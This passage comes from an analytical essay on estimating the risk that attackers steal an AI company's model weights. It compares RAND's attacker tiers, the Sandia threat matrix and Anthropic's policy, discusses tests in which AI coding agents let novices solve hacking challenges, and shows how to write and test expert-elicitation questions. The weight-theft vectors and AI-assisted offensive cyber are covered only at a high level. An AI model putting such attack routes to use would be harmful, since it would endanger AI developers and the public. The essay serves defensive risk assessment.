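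One attack vector in the 2026 study shows how hard it is to separate attackers from operations. The experts rated former employees as a feasible vector at every tier, including OC1. An expert might imagine an amateur who gets a former employee to talk, or a former employee who acts alone. The former employee no longer has access to the company, which fits OC1, but remembers things an ordinary amateur wouldn't know.

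### The strongest attacker, a typical one or the average

Experts who agree on the definition of a tier can picture different attackers within it. Suppose 25 criminal groups could each mount an OC3 operation against an AI company. One group would have a 70 percent chance of stealing the weights, six would have a 30 percent chance each, and the other 18 would have no chance. Three experts who know and agree on all of this could still give three different answers when asked how likely an OC3 operation is to succeed.

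| What the expert pictures | Answer | Score on RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest group | 70% | 4 |
| A typical group among those with a chance | 30% | 2 |
| The average of all 25 groups | 10% | 1 |

The average is (70 + 6 × 30) / 25 = 10 percent. Under RAND's rule for assigning protections, the attack would be infeasible according to this answer but feasible according to the other two. "Typical" is also ambiguous, since a fourth expert might take it to mean the median of all 25 groups, which has no chance.

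Under RAND's rule that a score applies to the most capable attacker in the tier, all of the experts would answer 70 percent. The rule is reasonable for a company that can lose its weights only once and can't choose who attacks it. If all 25 groups tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 96 percent, even though most of them are harmless.

The rule's main drawback is that the score overstates the typical threat. A police force that applied the 70 percent figure to all 25 groups would expect 17.5 thefts if each group tried once, but the correct number is 2.5. The score also depends on a single group. If the strongest one disbanded, the score would fall from 4 to 2, even though the other 24 hadn't changed.

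Experts also have to know that the strongest attacker exists. An expert who has never heard of the best group will follow the rule correctly and still answer 30 percent. This is probably a bigger problem for state operations, because the best of them usually stay secret.

The most capable attacker in a tier can also differ between attack vectors. Suppose an insider has a 90 percent chance of reaching the weights but only a 10 percent chance of getting the large file past the company's network monitoring, and for a gang of hackers the chances are reversed. Acting alone, each has a 9 percent chance of completing the theft. But OC3 would score a 5 for both steps, and a reader who multiplied the two best chances would get 81 percent. That figure would be right only if the two worked together, for example because the gang had bribed the insider.

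### What "state-proof" means

Much can depend on the choice of attacker, as an online discussion about AI security shows. One participant wrote that companies would need "state-proof" security, meaning SL5, once AI made AI research ten times faster. Another, who had worked in formal security, asked "Which SL5?" and replied that there was no such thing as state-proof security.

That was a fair question, because many security schemes have numbered levels. The second participant had guessed that the term came from an extension of ISA/IEC 62443, a set of security standards for industrial control systems, whose own levels go up to SL4. An industrial security engineer on a weight-theft panel could easily take "SL4" to mean the highest level of that scheme instead of the fourth of RAND's five.

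The first participant then defined security as "state-proof" if even a top-priority Chinese effort, such as one of the top three, would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. This implies a 10 to 20 percent chance of theft over two years, or about 5 to 11 percent a year at a constant rate. The participant's definition is much clearer than RAND's definition of SL5, which gives no probability or period.

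The second participant asked whose priorities the definition meant, and whether the theft would rank among the top three goals of the entire Chinese state, alongside the state's survival and above taking Taiwan. The participant argued that no available measures would give 80 percent protection against that for two years, and probably not even if the theft were a top-three priority only for the spies. The first participant explained that the definition referred to the three most important cyberattacks of the year, and quoted RAND's definition of OC5.

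The second participant agreed that this attacker was weaker than the other two, but still thought it unreasonable to expect a company to protect a file that was in use for two years. The clarification removed part of the disagreement and left a real one about what defenses can do.

The definition also covers only one country. If three states each made an independent effort of this kind with a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one theft within two years would be 27 to 49 percent, and someone might reasonably hesitate to call that "state-proof".

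### Other ways to classify attackers

RAND puts every attacker on a single scale, but other schemes rate several characteristics separately. One of the most detailed is the "generic threat matrix" from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center. *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) describes the matrix's eight levels, of which Level 1 is the most dangerous.

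| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical staff | Cyber knowledge | Physical knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Years to decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |
| 2 | High | High | Years to decades | Tens of tens | Medium | High | Medium |
| 3 | High | High | Months to years | Tens of tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | High | Weeks to months | Tens | High | Medium | Medium |
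| 5 | High | Medium | Weeks to months | Tens | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | Ones | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 7 | Medium | Medium | Months to years | Tens | Low | Low | Low |
| 8 | Low | Low | Days to weeks | Ones | Low | Low | Low |

"Intensity" is how much the attackers will risk for their goal, and "access" is their ability to place someone inside a restricted system. "Tens of tens" means several small teams that have limited contact with one another.

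The matrix numbers its levels in the opposite order from RAND's, so a "level 1 attacker" could be a hobbyist or a superpower, depending on the scale. The matrix also has no column for money. Duggan and colleagues treat funding as a "multiplier" that can improve other characteristics, because the value of money changes over time and is hard to translate into ability. Spending can also make attackers easier to detect, because buying skills or access means dealing with outsiders. RAND's dollar limits are easier to picture, but they will mean less as prices change.

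An attacker at Level 7 has more people and more time than one at Level 6, but ranks lower because its knowledge is weaker. RAND's scale can't show this kind of trade-off, because each tier has more of nearly everything than the one below it.

Few attackers match a level exactly, so analysts choose the closest one. Duggan and colleagues spaced the levels widely so that no attacker would be equally close to two neighboring levels, but some still are. One example is two unskilled people without access who have a few weeks to spend and are moderately determined and moderately secretive. They differ from Level 7 in time and staff, and from Level 8 in intensity and stealth, so they are equally close to both.

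The right level can also depend on whether one group or several carried out an attack. In 2007, attackers flooded the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic after the government moved a Soviet war memorial. Duggan and colleagues judged that such attackers could be at Levels 1 to 3, assuming a single organization was responsible. But many of the attacks came from ordinary computers, partly because someone had posted instructions online. If several groups had acted separately, the researchers would have had to rate each one, and some might have been near the bottom of the matrix.

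The matrix avoids familiar names for attackers. *Cyber Threat Metrics*, a later Sandia report (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012), justifies this by arguing that labels such as "hacker", "nation state" and "malicious insider" reinforce people's preconceptions about an attacker's motives and resources. An expert who hears "nation state" may think of the most sophisticated operation they have read about, even if the question concerns a small country with a small budget.

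Mateski and colleagues compare the matrix with Cyber Prep, a scheme from the US nonprofit MITRE. Cyber Prep has five levels, from "unsophisticated" to "advanced", and treats capability, intent and targeting separately. Targeting means how narrowly and persistently an attacker pursues a particular organization. Cyber Prep can therefore describe an attacker with high capability but low intent and targeting, a profile that a powerful state might have if it had no interest in AI. The matrix has no level for that combination, but having few levels makes it quicker to use.

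NIST's guide to risk assessment also has a five-step scale for attacker capability, from "very low" to "very high". It describes expertise, resources and opportunities in words, without numbers of people or dollars. The descriptions of the higher steps include the ability to support multiple successful attacks. This makes the scale awkward for questions about feasibility, because an expert who follows that wording has partly assumed the attacker will succeed before considering the company's defenses.

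### How Anthropic describes attackers

AI companies' safety policies often set security goals by naming the attackers that a model's protections should withstand. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names more powerful attackers for more powerful models. It also includes recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the recommendations concern individuals and "relatively small teams". Developers would need precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, the concern extends to well-resourced teams. Anthropic's example is a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. For models that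 could automate the work of large research teams, the concern extends to users backed by "top-tier states". In the last two cases, Anthropic expects developers would need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4.

These groups are mainly people who might misuse a model, so they are not directly comparable with RAND's tiers, which cover people who might steal one. A small team that couldn't break into an AI company might still get the weights from a state that had stolen them, or download them after a leak.

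The mention of top-tier states is also hard to reconcile with SL4, which isn't meant to stop these states' top-priority operations. An expert who reads "top-tier states" as OC5 would expect SL5. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying that the requirements should match the strongest plausible attackers.

But those attackers include only those not bound by a credible safety regime covering the whole industry. A highly capable organization could therefore stop counting as a threat by joining such a regime, even if its hackers remained just as skilled. In RAND's scheme, it would stay in the same tier.

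Anthropic also treats insiders separately. Its recommendations for when AI can automate research cover employees with the greatest possible access, including the chief executive. This avoids the mixture in OC3 but sets a much higher standard than most people would associate with "insider threats".

ASL-3, Anthropic's earlier standard for protecting its more dangerous models, was narrower. It excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, as well as state programs that specifically targeted the company, for example with new methods of attack. It still covered state programs that used broad, untargeted techniques, so whether the standard covered a country depended on how that country attacked.

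Until May 2025, ASL-3 excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic (2026). The revised standard excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. An expert's judgment about whether ASL-3 was enough to stop "insiders" could therefore have become wrong without any change in the company's defenses.

### One engineer in several classes

Suppose an engineer at an AI company copies the weights for a foreign intelligence agency over two months. The engineer works alone, has moderate computer skills and direct access to the weights, and is fairly good at keeping secrets. They know nothing about getting past guards and locks, and they would give up if they seriously expected to go to prison.

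| Scheme | The engineer alone | The whole operation, including the agency |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's tiers | OC3 | OC4, or OC5 if the theft is a top priority |
| Generic threat matrix | Level 6 | Level 1, if the agency has the highest rating in every column |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard after May 2025 | Covered, unless the engineer counts as sophisticated | Not covered |

Level 6 is the matrix's closest match for the engineer, agreeing in four of the seven columns. But access is low at Level 6, and the engineer's high access is what makes this thief dangerous. Duggan and colleagues suggest Level 6 for Joseph Konopka, an American who recruited followers in an internet chat room and vandalized power substations. An expert who knew only the level would have no reason to think that the engineer could copy the weights tomorrow and Konopka could not.

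Two experts could agree about everything the engineer does and still disagree about whether the case is an OC3 or an OC5 operation. If they used the case as evidence, one would raise the score for insiders and the other the score for states.

### Amateurs with AI

RAND defines its attacker tiers by number of people, time and money, but AI is changing what one person can do with a given amount of time and money. The clearest evidence comes from tests using "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which people break into a practice system to find hidden text.

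In an earlier RAND study, volunteers worked on such challenges for up to eight hours with the help of leading chatbots from August 2025. Even people with technical backgrounds, including some in cybersecurity, found the harder ones very difficult. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, using models publicly available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions required no meaningful knowledge of hacking. A person only had to watch over the tool and step in when a program got stuck.

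That $20 is 2 percent of the OC1 budget, and an hour is a small part of "several days". Does an amateur with such a tool still count as OC1?

One view is that an amateur who rents an expert AI model still belongs in OC1, because the attacker is still one person with little expertise, a few days and less than $1,000. RAND's scores estimate feasibility at the time of the study, so an expert who rates OC1 today should assume today's tools. The generic threat matrix also supports this view, because its measure of knowledge excludes any skill that attackers find or buy outside their own organization, which would include a rented model's expertise.

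The other answer is that an amateur's operation belongs in OC2 or higher if it does what only a professional could do in 2024. OC1 covers operations comparable to what a person with limited expertise could carry out, and in 2024 experts pictured that person without a tool that could hack a system almost unaided.

Suppose that in 2024 an attack had a 10 percent chance of success for an amateur and a 45 percent chance for a professional. Suppose AI then makes amateurs as good as professionals without improving professionals.

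| | The amateur is still OC1 | The amateur is now OC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for OC1 | Rises from 1 to 3 | Stays at 1 |
| Score for OC2 | Stays at 3 | Stays at 3 |
| Level at which protection starts | Moves from SL2 to SL1 | Stays at SL2 |
| Number of OC2 operations | Stays the same | Rises |

If amateurs stay in OC1, the 2024 scores are out of date, and a company that still relies on them will underestimate amateurs. If amateurs move to a higher tier, the scores remain correct but apply to different people. SL1 would still stop OC1 operations, but that would not help a company much if hardly anyone was still limited to OC1.

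Moving amateurs up also makes the number of operations much more important. Suppose a company's defenses stop 98 percent of OC2 operations. With 20 independent operations a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 33 percent. With 200, it is about 98 percent, even though the defenses and the OC2 score are the same.

A panel can easily contain experts of both kinds. Some would rate the amateur in this example at 45 percent and others would rate "OC1" at 10 percent, even though they all agreed about what AI can do. If the panel split evenly, the average would be 27.5 percent, or a score of 2, which is wrong under either definition.

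AI agents also make it harder to classify attackers by headcount. In the attack on print-management servers in August 2026, one person directed a few hundred AI agents. That was a one-person operation, as in OC1 or OC2, but counting the agents as workers would put it closer to OC4. Money might be a better measure, because attackers have to pay for computing power, but the same budget will buy more hacking each time the price of AI falls.

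AI also improves only some of what an attacker needs. It can write an exploit for an amateur, but it doesn't provide legal cover, the ability to intercept phone calls or a job inside the company. The result may be an attacker with the technical skill of OC3 and the access of OC1, which a single scale can't represent. The generic threat matrix could in principle show high knowledge beside low access, but Duggan and colleagues assumed that one person or a handful of people would never have high knowledge, because they couldn't run a research program or share information widely. AI makes that assumption much less reliable.

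The tests don't show that amateurs can now steal weights from a leading AI company. Nobody was defending the practice systems, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may help defenders too. They argue that future tests should include people who try to detect and stop the attack. The results are more relevant to companies with poor security. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many systems with known, unpatched flaws now or very soon.

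They also saw one AI model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. A real amateur's AI might likewise find a way in that a skilled intruder had left open. If it then copied the weights, an expert would have to decide whether to attribute the theft to the amateur, the professional or both.

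## Writing a question that experts read the same way

The question "Is it feasible for a state to steal the weights?" leaves each expert to decide at least eight things. The question writer can settle these one at a time, each time removing a misreading that could change the answer.

### Building the question

The writer defines the attacker first, because "a state" could mean a small country's routine operation or a superpower's top priority. For example, the writer could specify one operation by a foreign intelligence agency with 100 staff and up to $10 million to spend, which matches RAND's benchmark for OC4. The $10 million would exclude wages and any tools the agency already owns. Otherwise, one expert might include the full cost of every tool while another includes only the additional cost of the operation. The writer also asks about whichever foreign agency would be best at stealing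 the weights, so that experts don't picture a typical one.

The target is harder to describe. Real companies keep their defenses secret, and some experts will know more about them than others. The writer can instead invent a company that has the protections in RAND's SL3 benchmark but none of the stricter ones, and attach a summary of the SL3 protections. This stops experts from imagining the less secure company that RAND used for its scores. The writer can also specify that the company stays at SL3 but installs software updates and reacts to intruders it discovers. Otherwise, one expert might assume that it never reacts, and another that it upgrades to SL4 halfway through the operation.

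The agency succeeds if it gets a copy that scores at least 95 percent as high as the original on the company's standard tests. A compressed copy can therefore count, but an encrypted file without its key can't, and neither can a model distilled from the original's answers. The copy may come from anyone's computers, including a cloud provider's.

The deadline is 18 months after the agency begins preparing, so an expert has to count both the preparation and the time the agency needs after it first gets into the company's network.

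Experts also need to know whether to assume that the agency tries to steal the weights, because those who allow for the chance that it never tries will give lower estimates. The question's writer tells them to assume that it does try, whether or not it already knows of a weakness, and that fear of exposure doesn't stop it.

The theft counts even if the company notices, as long as the agency ends up with a working copy. If the question didn't specify this, some experts would count only thefts that stay secret.

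The writer sets the start of the operation at January 1, 2027, because without a date some experts would assume the AI tools available in 2026 and others those available in 2028. The writer also lets the agency use anything that becomes available before the deadline.

Finally, the experts need to know what kind of answer to give. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend asking for frequencies where possible, because people find them less ambiguous than probabilities. The writer therefore asks how often the agency would succeed if it ran the same operation 100 times. The guide also recommends asking for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, so that experts consider the extremes before settling on a number.

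This format helps separate luck from doubt. The phishing specialist from the earlier example, who thinks the attacker needs luck, might answer "10, 20 and 15". The hardware specialist, who thinks either every operation would work or none would, might answer "0, 100 and 15". If they gave only the last number, their answers would be identical.

"Best guess" needs a definition too. Hemming and colleagues leave users free to interpret it as a mean, a median or the most likely value. For the hardware specialist, the mean is 15 but both the median and the most likely value are 0. The writer asks for the average, which gives this finished question:

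> On January 1, 2027, a foreign intelligence agency begins one operation to steal the weights of an AI company's newest model. It is the foreign agency that would be best at this. It has 100 staff for the operation and can spend up to $10 million, not counting wages or tools it already owns. The company keeps its defenses at the level described in the attached summary, installs routine software updates, and responds to any intruders it discovers. The agency goes ahead whether or not it already knows of a weakness, and fear of exposure doesn't stop it. It can use any method and any technology available at the time. It succeeds if, by June 30, 2028, it has a copy of the weights that scores at least 95 percent as high as the original on the company's standard tests. The copy can come from any computer or storage device, and it counts even if someone notices the theft. A new model trained on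 the original's answers doesn't count. If this operation ran 100 separate times from the same starting point, in how many would the agency succeed? Give the lowest plausible number, then the highest, and then the average you would expect.

The question has grown from ten words to more than 200, but a clairvoyant might still need to ask whether a bribed employee counts as one of the 100 staff before answering it.

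### How far experts differ on a well-defined question

Researchers have asked experts similar questions about a single step in an attack. *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* (Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt, 2012) covers attacks that use a software flaw to run the attacker's code on someone else's computer. The researchers described 24 scenarios, with 16 attacks on servers and eight on clients, such as employees' computers. They used earlier research, a pilot study and interviews to choose which factors to study. They combined the experts' answers using Cooke's classical method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers.

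The expected success rate ranged from 15 to 67 percent for servers and from 43 to 67 percent for clients, depending on the scenario. On RAND's scale, the server estimates range from a score of 1 to 4. Experts who are asked only whether attackers can run code on a server could therefore disagree widely just because they pictured different scenarios.

These figures combine the experts' answers. A related survey by the same research group, *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks*, shows how much individual answers can differ. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues questioned 15 participants in an international cyber defense exercise. The respondents already knew the network they would be using, so they should all have pictured the same computers and defenses. The researchers also explained the scenario and the answer scale, and illustrated each question with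 a diagram.

In every scenario, the attacker could connect to the target machine and had an exploit for one of its flaws. The researchers varied whether the attacker had a user account on the target service, how severe the flaw was, and whether the machine had a protection that makes it harder to run code placed in its memory. The table gives the average estimated chance of success, with the standard deviation in parentheses to show how much the answers varied.

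| Attacker's position | Memory protection on | Memory protection off |
|---|---|---|
| Account, high-severity flaw | 86% (8 points) | 81% (15 points) |
| Account, medium-severity flaw | 75% (12 points) | 66% (14 points) |
| No account, high-severity flaw | 55% (25 points) | 52% (30 points) |
| No account, medium-severity flaw | 43% (22 points) | 44% (29 points) |

The respondents agreed fairly well when the attacker had an account, but not when the attacker had none. In two of the scenarios, their answers were about as spread out as numbers picked at random between 0 and 100 percent, which would have a standard deviation of about 29 points. Yet their confidence hardly changed, averaging 3.2 to 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5 with an account and 3.1 to 3.3 without one.

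Some of the spread could still come from the wording. The researchers told respondents to "assume that you are to carry out" the attack, so each respondent pictured a different attacker. One rated their own security expertise as nonexistent and three rated theirs as very high. The researchers also described medium-severity flaws as requiring a login, even in the two scenarios where the attacker had no account. In those scenarios, one respondent could reasonably have answered close to zero, while another could have assumed that the attacker would steal a password first.

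The chance of success can depend heavily on the attacker's skill. *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts* (Holm and Sommestad, 2017) reports 1,223 attempts with ready-made exploits chosen using an automated scanner. Only eight attempts (0.7 percent) succeeded, all with the same exploit. The paper concludes that such attacks were too complicated for novices who couldn't adapt an exploit to its target. At the time, AI agents couldn't yet adapt exploits for them. The tests are not directly comparable with the survey, but they suggest that the chance of success could be very different depending on whether "you" means a beginner or a professional.

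Better wording probably wouldn't have removed all the disagreement. Access and the severity of the flaw together explained only about a third of the variation in the answers. Most of the rest came from people who knew the same network answering the same question differently. Miller, Appleby and colleagues, who study how security experts' judgments vary, point out that data on uncommon attacks are limited and technology keeps changing, so experts may interpret the same system's risks differently. Weight theft is much less familiar than running code on a server, so a panel's answers about it will probably have a spread of 20 or 30 points even if everyone reads the question as intended.

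Experts who agree on what a question means can still answer it wrongly. In a follow-up study, *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues compared the estimates with attacks that took place during the exercise and found the estimates fairly inaccurate. They concluded that giving more weight to respondents with more expertise would probably help.

### Testing a question before using it

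Hemming and colleagues advise organizers to have at least two specialists review draft questions, preferably people who won't be on the panel. Organizers can learn more by asking these reviewers to restate each question in their own words before answering it.

A reviewer might restate the finished question as "How likely is it that China gets our weights by mid-2028?" This reviewer has replaced the invented company with their own employer and may have forgotten to assume that China attempts the theft. The writer could fix this by giving the company a fictional name and repeating the assumption in the question's last paragraph.

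Some reviewers will just repeat the question's words, so the organizer should also ask about specific cases. Would it count if the agency bribed a cloud provider's technician? What if the company discovered the theft on the third day, but the agency already had a copy? If two reviewers disagree about a case, the question needs rewording.

Another test is to change one detail of the finished question for half the panel. For example, that half's version could count only thefts nobody notices. If both halves answer 40 percent, the experts may think the company would never notice a theft, or they may have overlooked the difference. The organizer can ask them which.

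With a small panel, this test can miss even large effects. If 12 experts split into two groups of six and individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the group averages could easily differ by 14 points by chance. Giving everyone both versions is more informative, but experts who see them side by side will notice what changed and may adjust their answers because they think they should. Putting other questions between the two versions makes this less likely.

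The organizer can also check whether each expert's answers are consistent. The following rules apply if the rest of the question stays the same:

- Allowing the attacker more time or money should never lower the chance of success.
- Adding a defense should never raise it.
- The chance of an unnoticed theft can't be higher than the chance of any theft.
- The chance that the agency tries and succeeds can't be higher than the chance that it succeeds if it tries.
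- The chance of success by any method can't be lower than the chance by one particular method.

The exercise survey illustrates the second rule. In three of the four pairs of scenarios, the average chance of success was higher with the memory protection on than with it off. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may be noise. The researchers suggest that attackers could adapt their exploits to get around the protection. That would explain why the protection made no difference, but not why it would help the attacker. An organizer who noticed this pattern in one respondent's answers could ask whether that respondent had misread the diagram.

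Ambiguous wording can also make an expert's answers look inconsistent. Suppose an expert gives "an 18-month operation" a 30 percent chance of success and "a three-year operation" 25 percent. If the expert took the second phrase to mean that the intruders stay in the network for three years, the lower figure makes sense, because the company has more time to find them. Asking about success "within three years" removes the ambiguity, because an agency that has three years can still finish in 18 months. Similarly, with a budget of "up to $10 million", the agency can spend less if spending the full amount would attract attention.

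These checks can't detect a misreading that everyone shares. A panel that wrongly leaves out cloud providers could pass every one of them.

### Discussion between two rounds of answers

The IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), which Hemming and colleagues describe, lets experts correct misreadings of a question after they have answered it. Researchers developed it after the Australian government asked for help with biosecurity decisions, such as how to keep out foreign pests. They later refined and tested it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011.

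The experts first meet the organizers, ask about the questions and then answer them privately. The organizers send everyone a graph of the answers, labeled with code names. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The experts discuss this and then answer again privately. The organizers usually combine the final answers by averaging the lowest values, the highest values and the best guesses separately.

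Experts don't have to agree by the end, because the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and let them examine each other's evidence. Suppose half of a panel answers the finished question with an average of 10 percent and the other half with an average of 60 percent. When the facilitator asks why the agency would succeed so often, someone in the second group says it could copy the weights from a cloud provider. Several people in the first group realize they had considered only the company's own computers. In the second round, the first group's average rises to 35 percent. The remaining 25-point gap is more likely to be a real disagreement about what the agency can do.

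The facilitator should add any such clarification to the written question before the second round. Otherwise, an expert who missed the discussion will answer the old version, and readers of the results won't know what the panel decided.

Hemming and colleagues cite research in which adding a single discussion stage made answers more accurate. In one example they give, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts put it at 0.5 or less, but the remaining estimate was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, compared with a true figure of 0.14.

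Most of that improvement came from correcting one expert's extreme answer. The median was at most 0.5 even before the discussion, so an organizer could have avoided most of the error by using it instead of the average. But the median wouldn't have shown whether that expert used the wrong unit, misread the question or knew something the others didn't.

It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from settling meanings, since experts share evidence in the same discussion. The right answer eventually becomes known in forecasting tournaments and wildlife surveys, but rarely in cases of weight theft. An official whose estimate depends on a secret operation can't explain the estimate to the rest of the panel. Discussion should still help with misreadings, because people can usually say what they think a question means without revealing secrets.

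IDEA panels avoid some of the anchoring that may have affected RAND's scores, because experts give their own numbers before seeing anyone else's. Hemming and colleagues also recommend holding back background data until after the first round.

If the question asks for a quantity, such as cost or time, experts also say how confident they are that the true value lies within their range. The organizers use this to put all the ranges on the same scale. For an 80 percent range, the formulas are:

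lower limit = B − (B − L) × 80 / C

upper limit = B + (U − B) × 80 / C

Here B is the best guess, L and U are the expert's lowest and highest values, and C is the expert's confidence in percent. Suppose an expert thinks an operation would cost between $2 million and $10 million, with a best guess of $4 million and 60 percent confidence. The adjusted range is about $1.3 million to $12 million. Another expert who gave the same three figures with 80 percent confidence would keep the original range. Without the adjustment, the two would appear to agree about how uncertain the cost is.

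### What precision costs

Precise questions take a lot of time. Asking about three deadlines for each of RAND's 190 combinations of vector and tier would take 570 questions. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, so an expert would need between 29 and 38 days to answer them all once. Dividing the questions among panels of ten experts, with at most 20 questions per panel, would require 29 panels and 290 people, about nine times as many as RAND interviewed in 2024.

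Few decisions need all 570 answers. RAND's rule for assigning protections uses only the 20 percent cutoff, and an attack that exceeds that cutoff for one tier also exceeds it for all higher tiers. The organizer can therefore ask experts to name, for each vector, the lowest tier with more than a 20 percent chance of success. This requires 38 questions instead of 190 and takes two to three days.

The organizer can then ask fully specified questions where the answer would affect a decision. For the line between SL3 and SL4, these could cover the eight vectors that RAND counts as feasible only for the top two tiers. Asking about each for OC3 and OC4 makes 16 questions, which fit into one day. If answers to the first round of short questions show that AI has moved other attacks close to the cutoff, the organizer can ask about those instead.

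A precise question doesn't require a precise answer, though some experts will object that such a question produces false precision, as Kent's "poets" did about exact odds. An expert can answer the finished question with "5, 60 and 25", and readers will know what the 25 refers to and how unsure the expert is. False precision enters if someone averages ten such answers and reports a 27.4 percent chance of theft. Rounding the average and publishing every expert's range makes the result less misleading.

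The objection is stronger against details that nobody can use. Experts may have no idea whether an agency with 120 staff would do better than one with 100. Testing two versions of the question can show which details matter. If reviewers give the same answers for $10 million and $20 million and can explain why, the writer can replace the exact budget with a range and shorten the question.

Making a question precise also limits where its answers apply. Holm and colleagues warn that because their respondents all had the same network in mind, the results are hard to generalize to other networks. The finished question has the same weakness, since its answers apply to one invented company from January 2027 to June 2028. A real company would have to work out how its defenses differ from those in the attached summary and which differences would change the experts' answers.

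Another objection is that experts who answer detailed questions about a list of attacks will overlook attacks that aren't on it. RAND assumes that some attack vectors, especially ones available to states, are unknown to security experts. The finished question partly avoids this problem by allowing any method, but experts may still think only of familiar ones.

The organizer can therefore add an open question, such as "What could affect the chance of theft that we haven't asked about?" Holm and colleagues did this and received five different suggestions, including system monitoring and misconfigured services, each from only one respondent. The researchers took the lack of overlap as a sign that they hadn't missed anything important. It could also mean that each respondent filled a different gap in the scenario. In informal discussions after the exercise, the respondents identified several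 other factors that the researchers thought worth studying.

In a two-round study, the facilitator can raise these suggestions in the discussion and ask the experts how much each one would change their estimates. An official who knows of a secret method may not be able to describe it, but can at least say whether their estimate accounts for something that isn't on the list.
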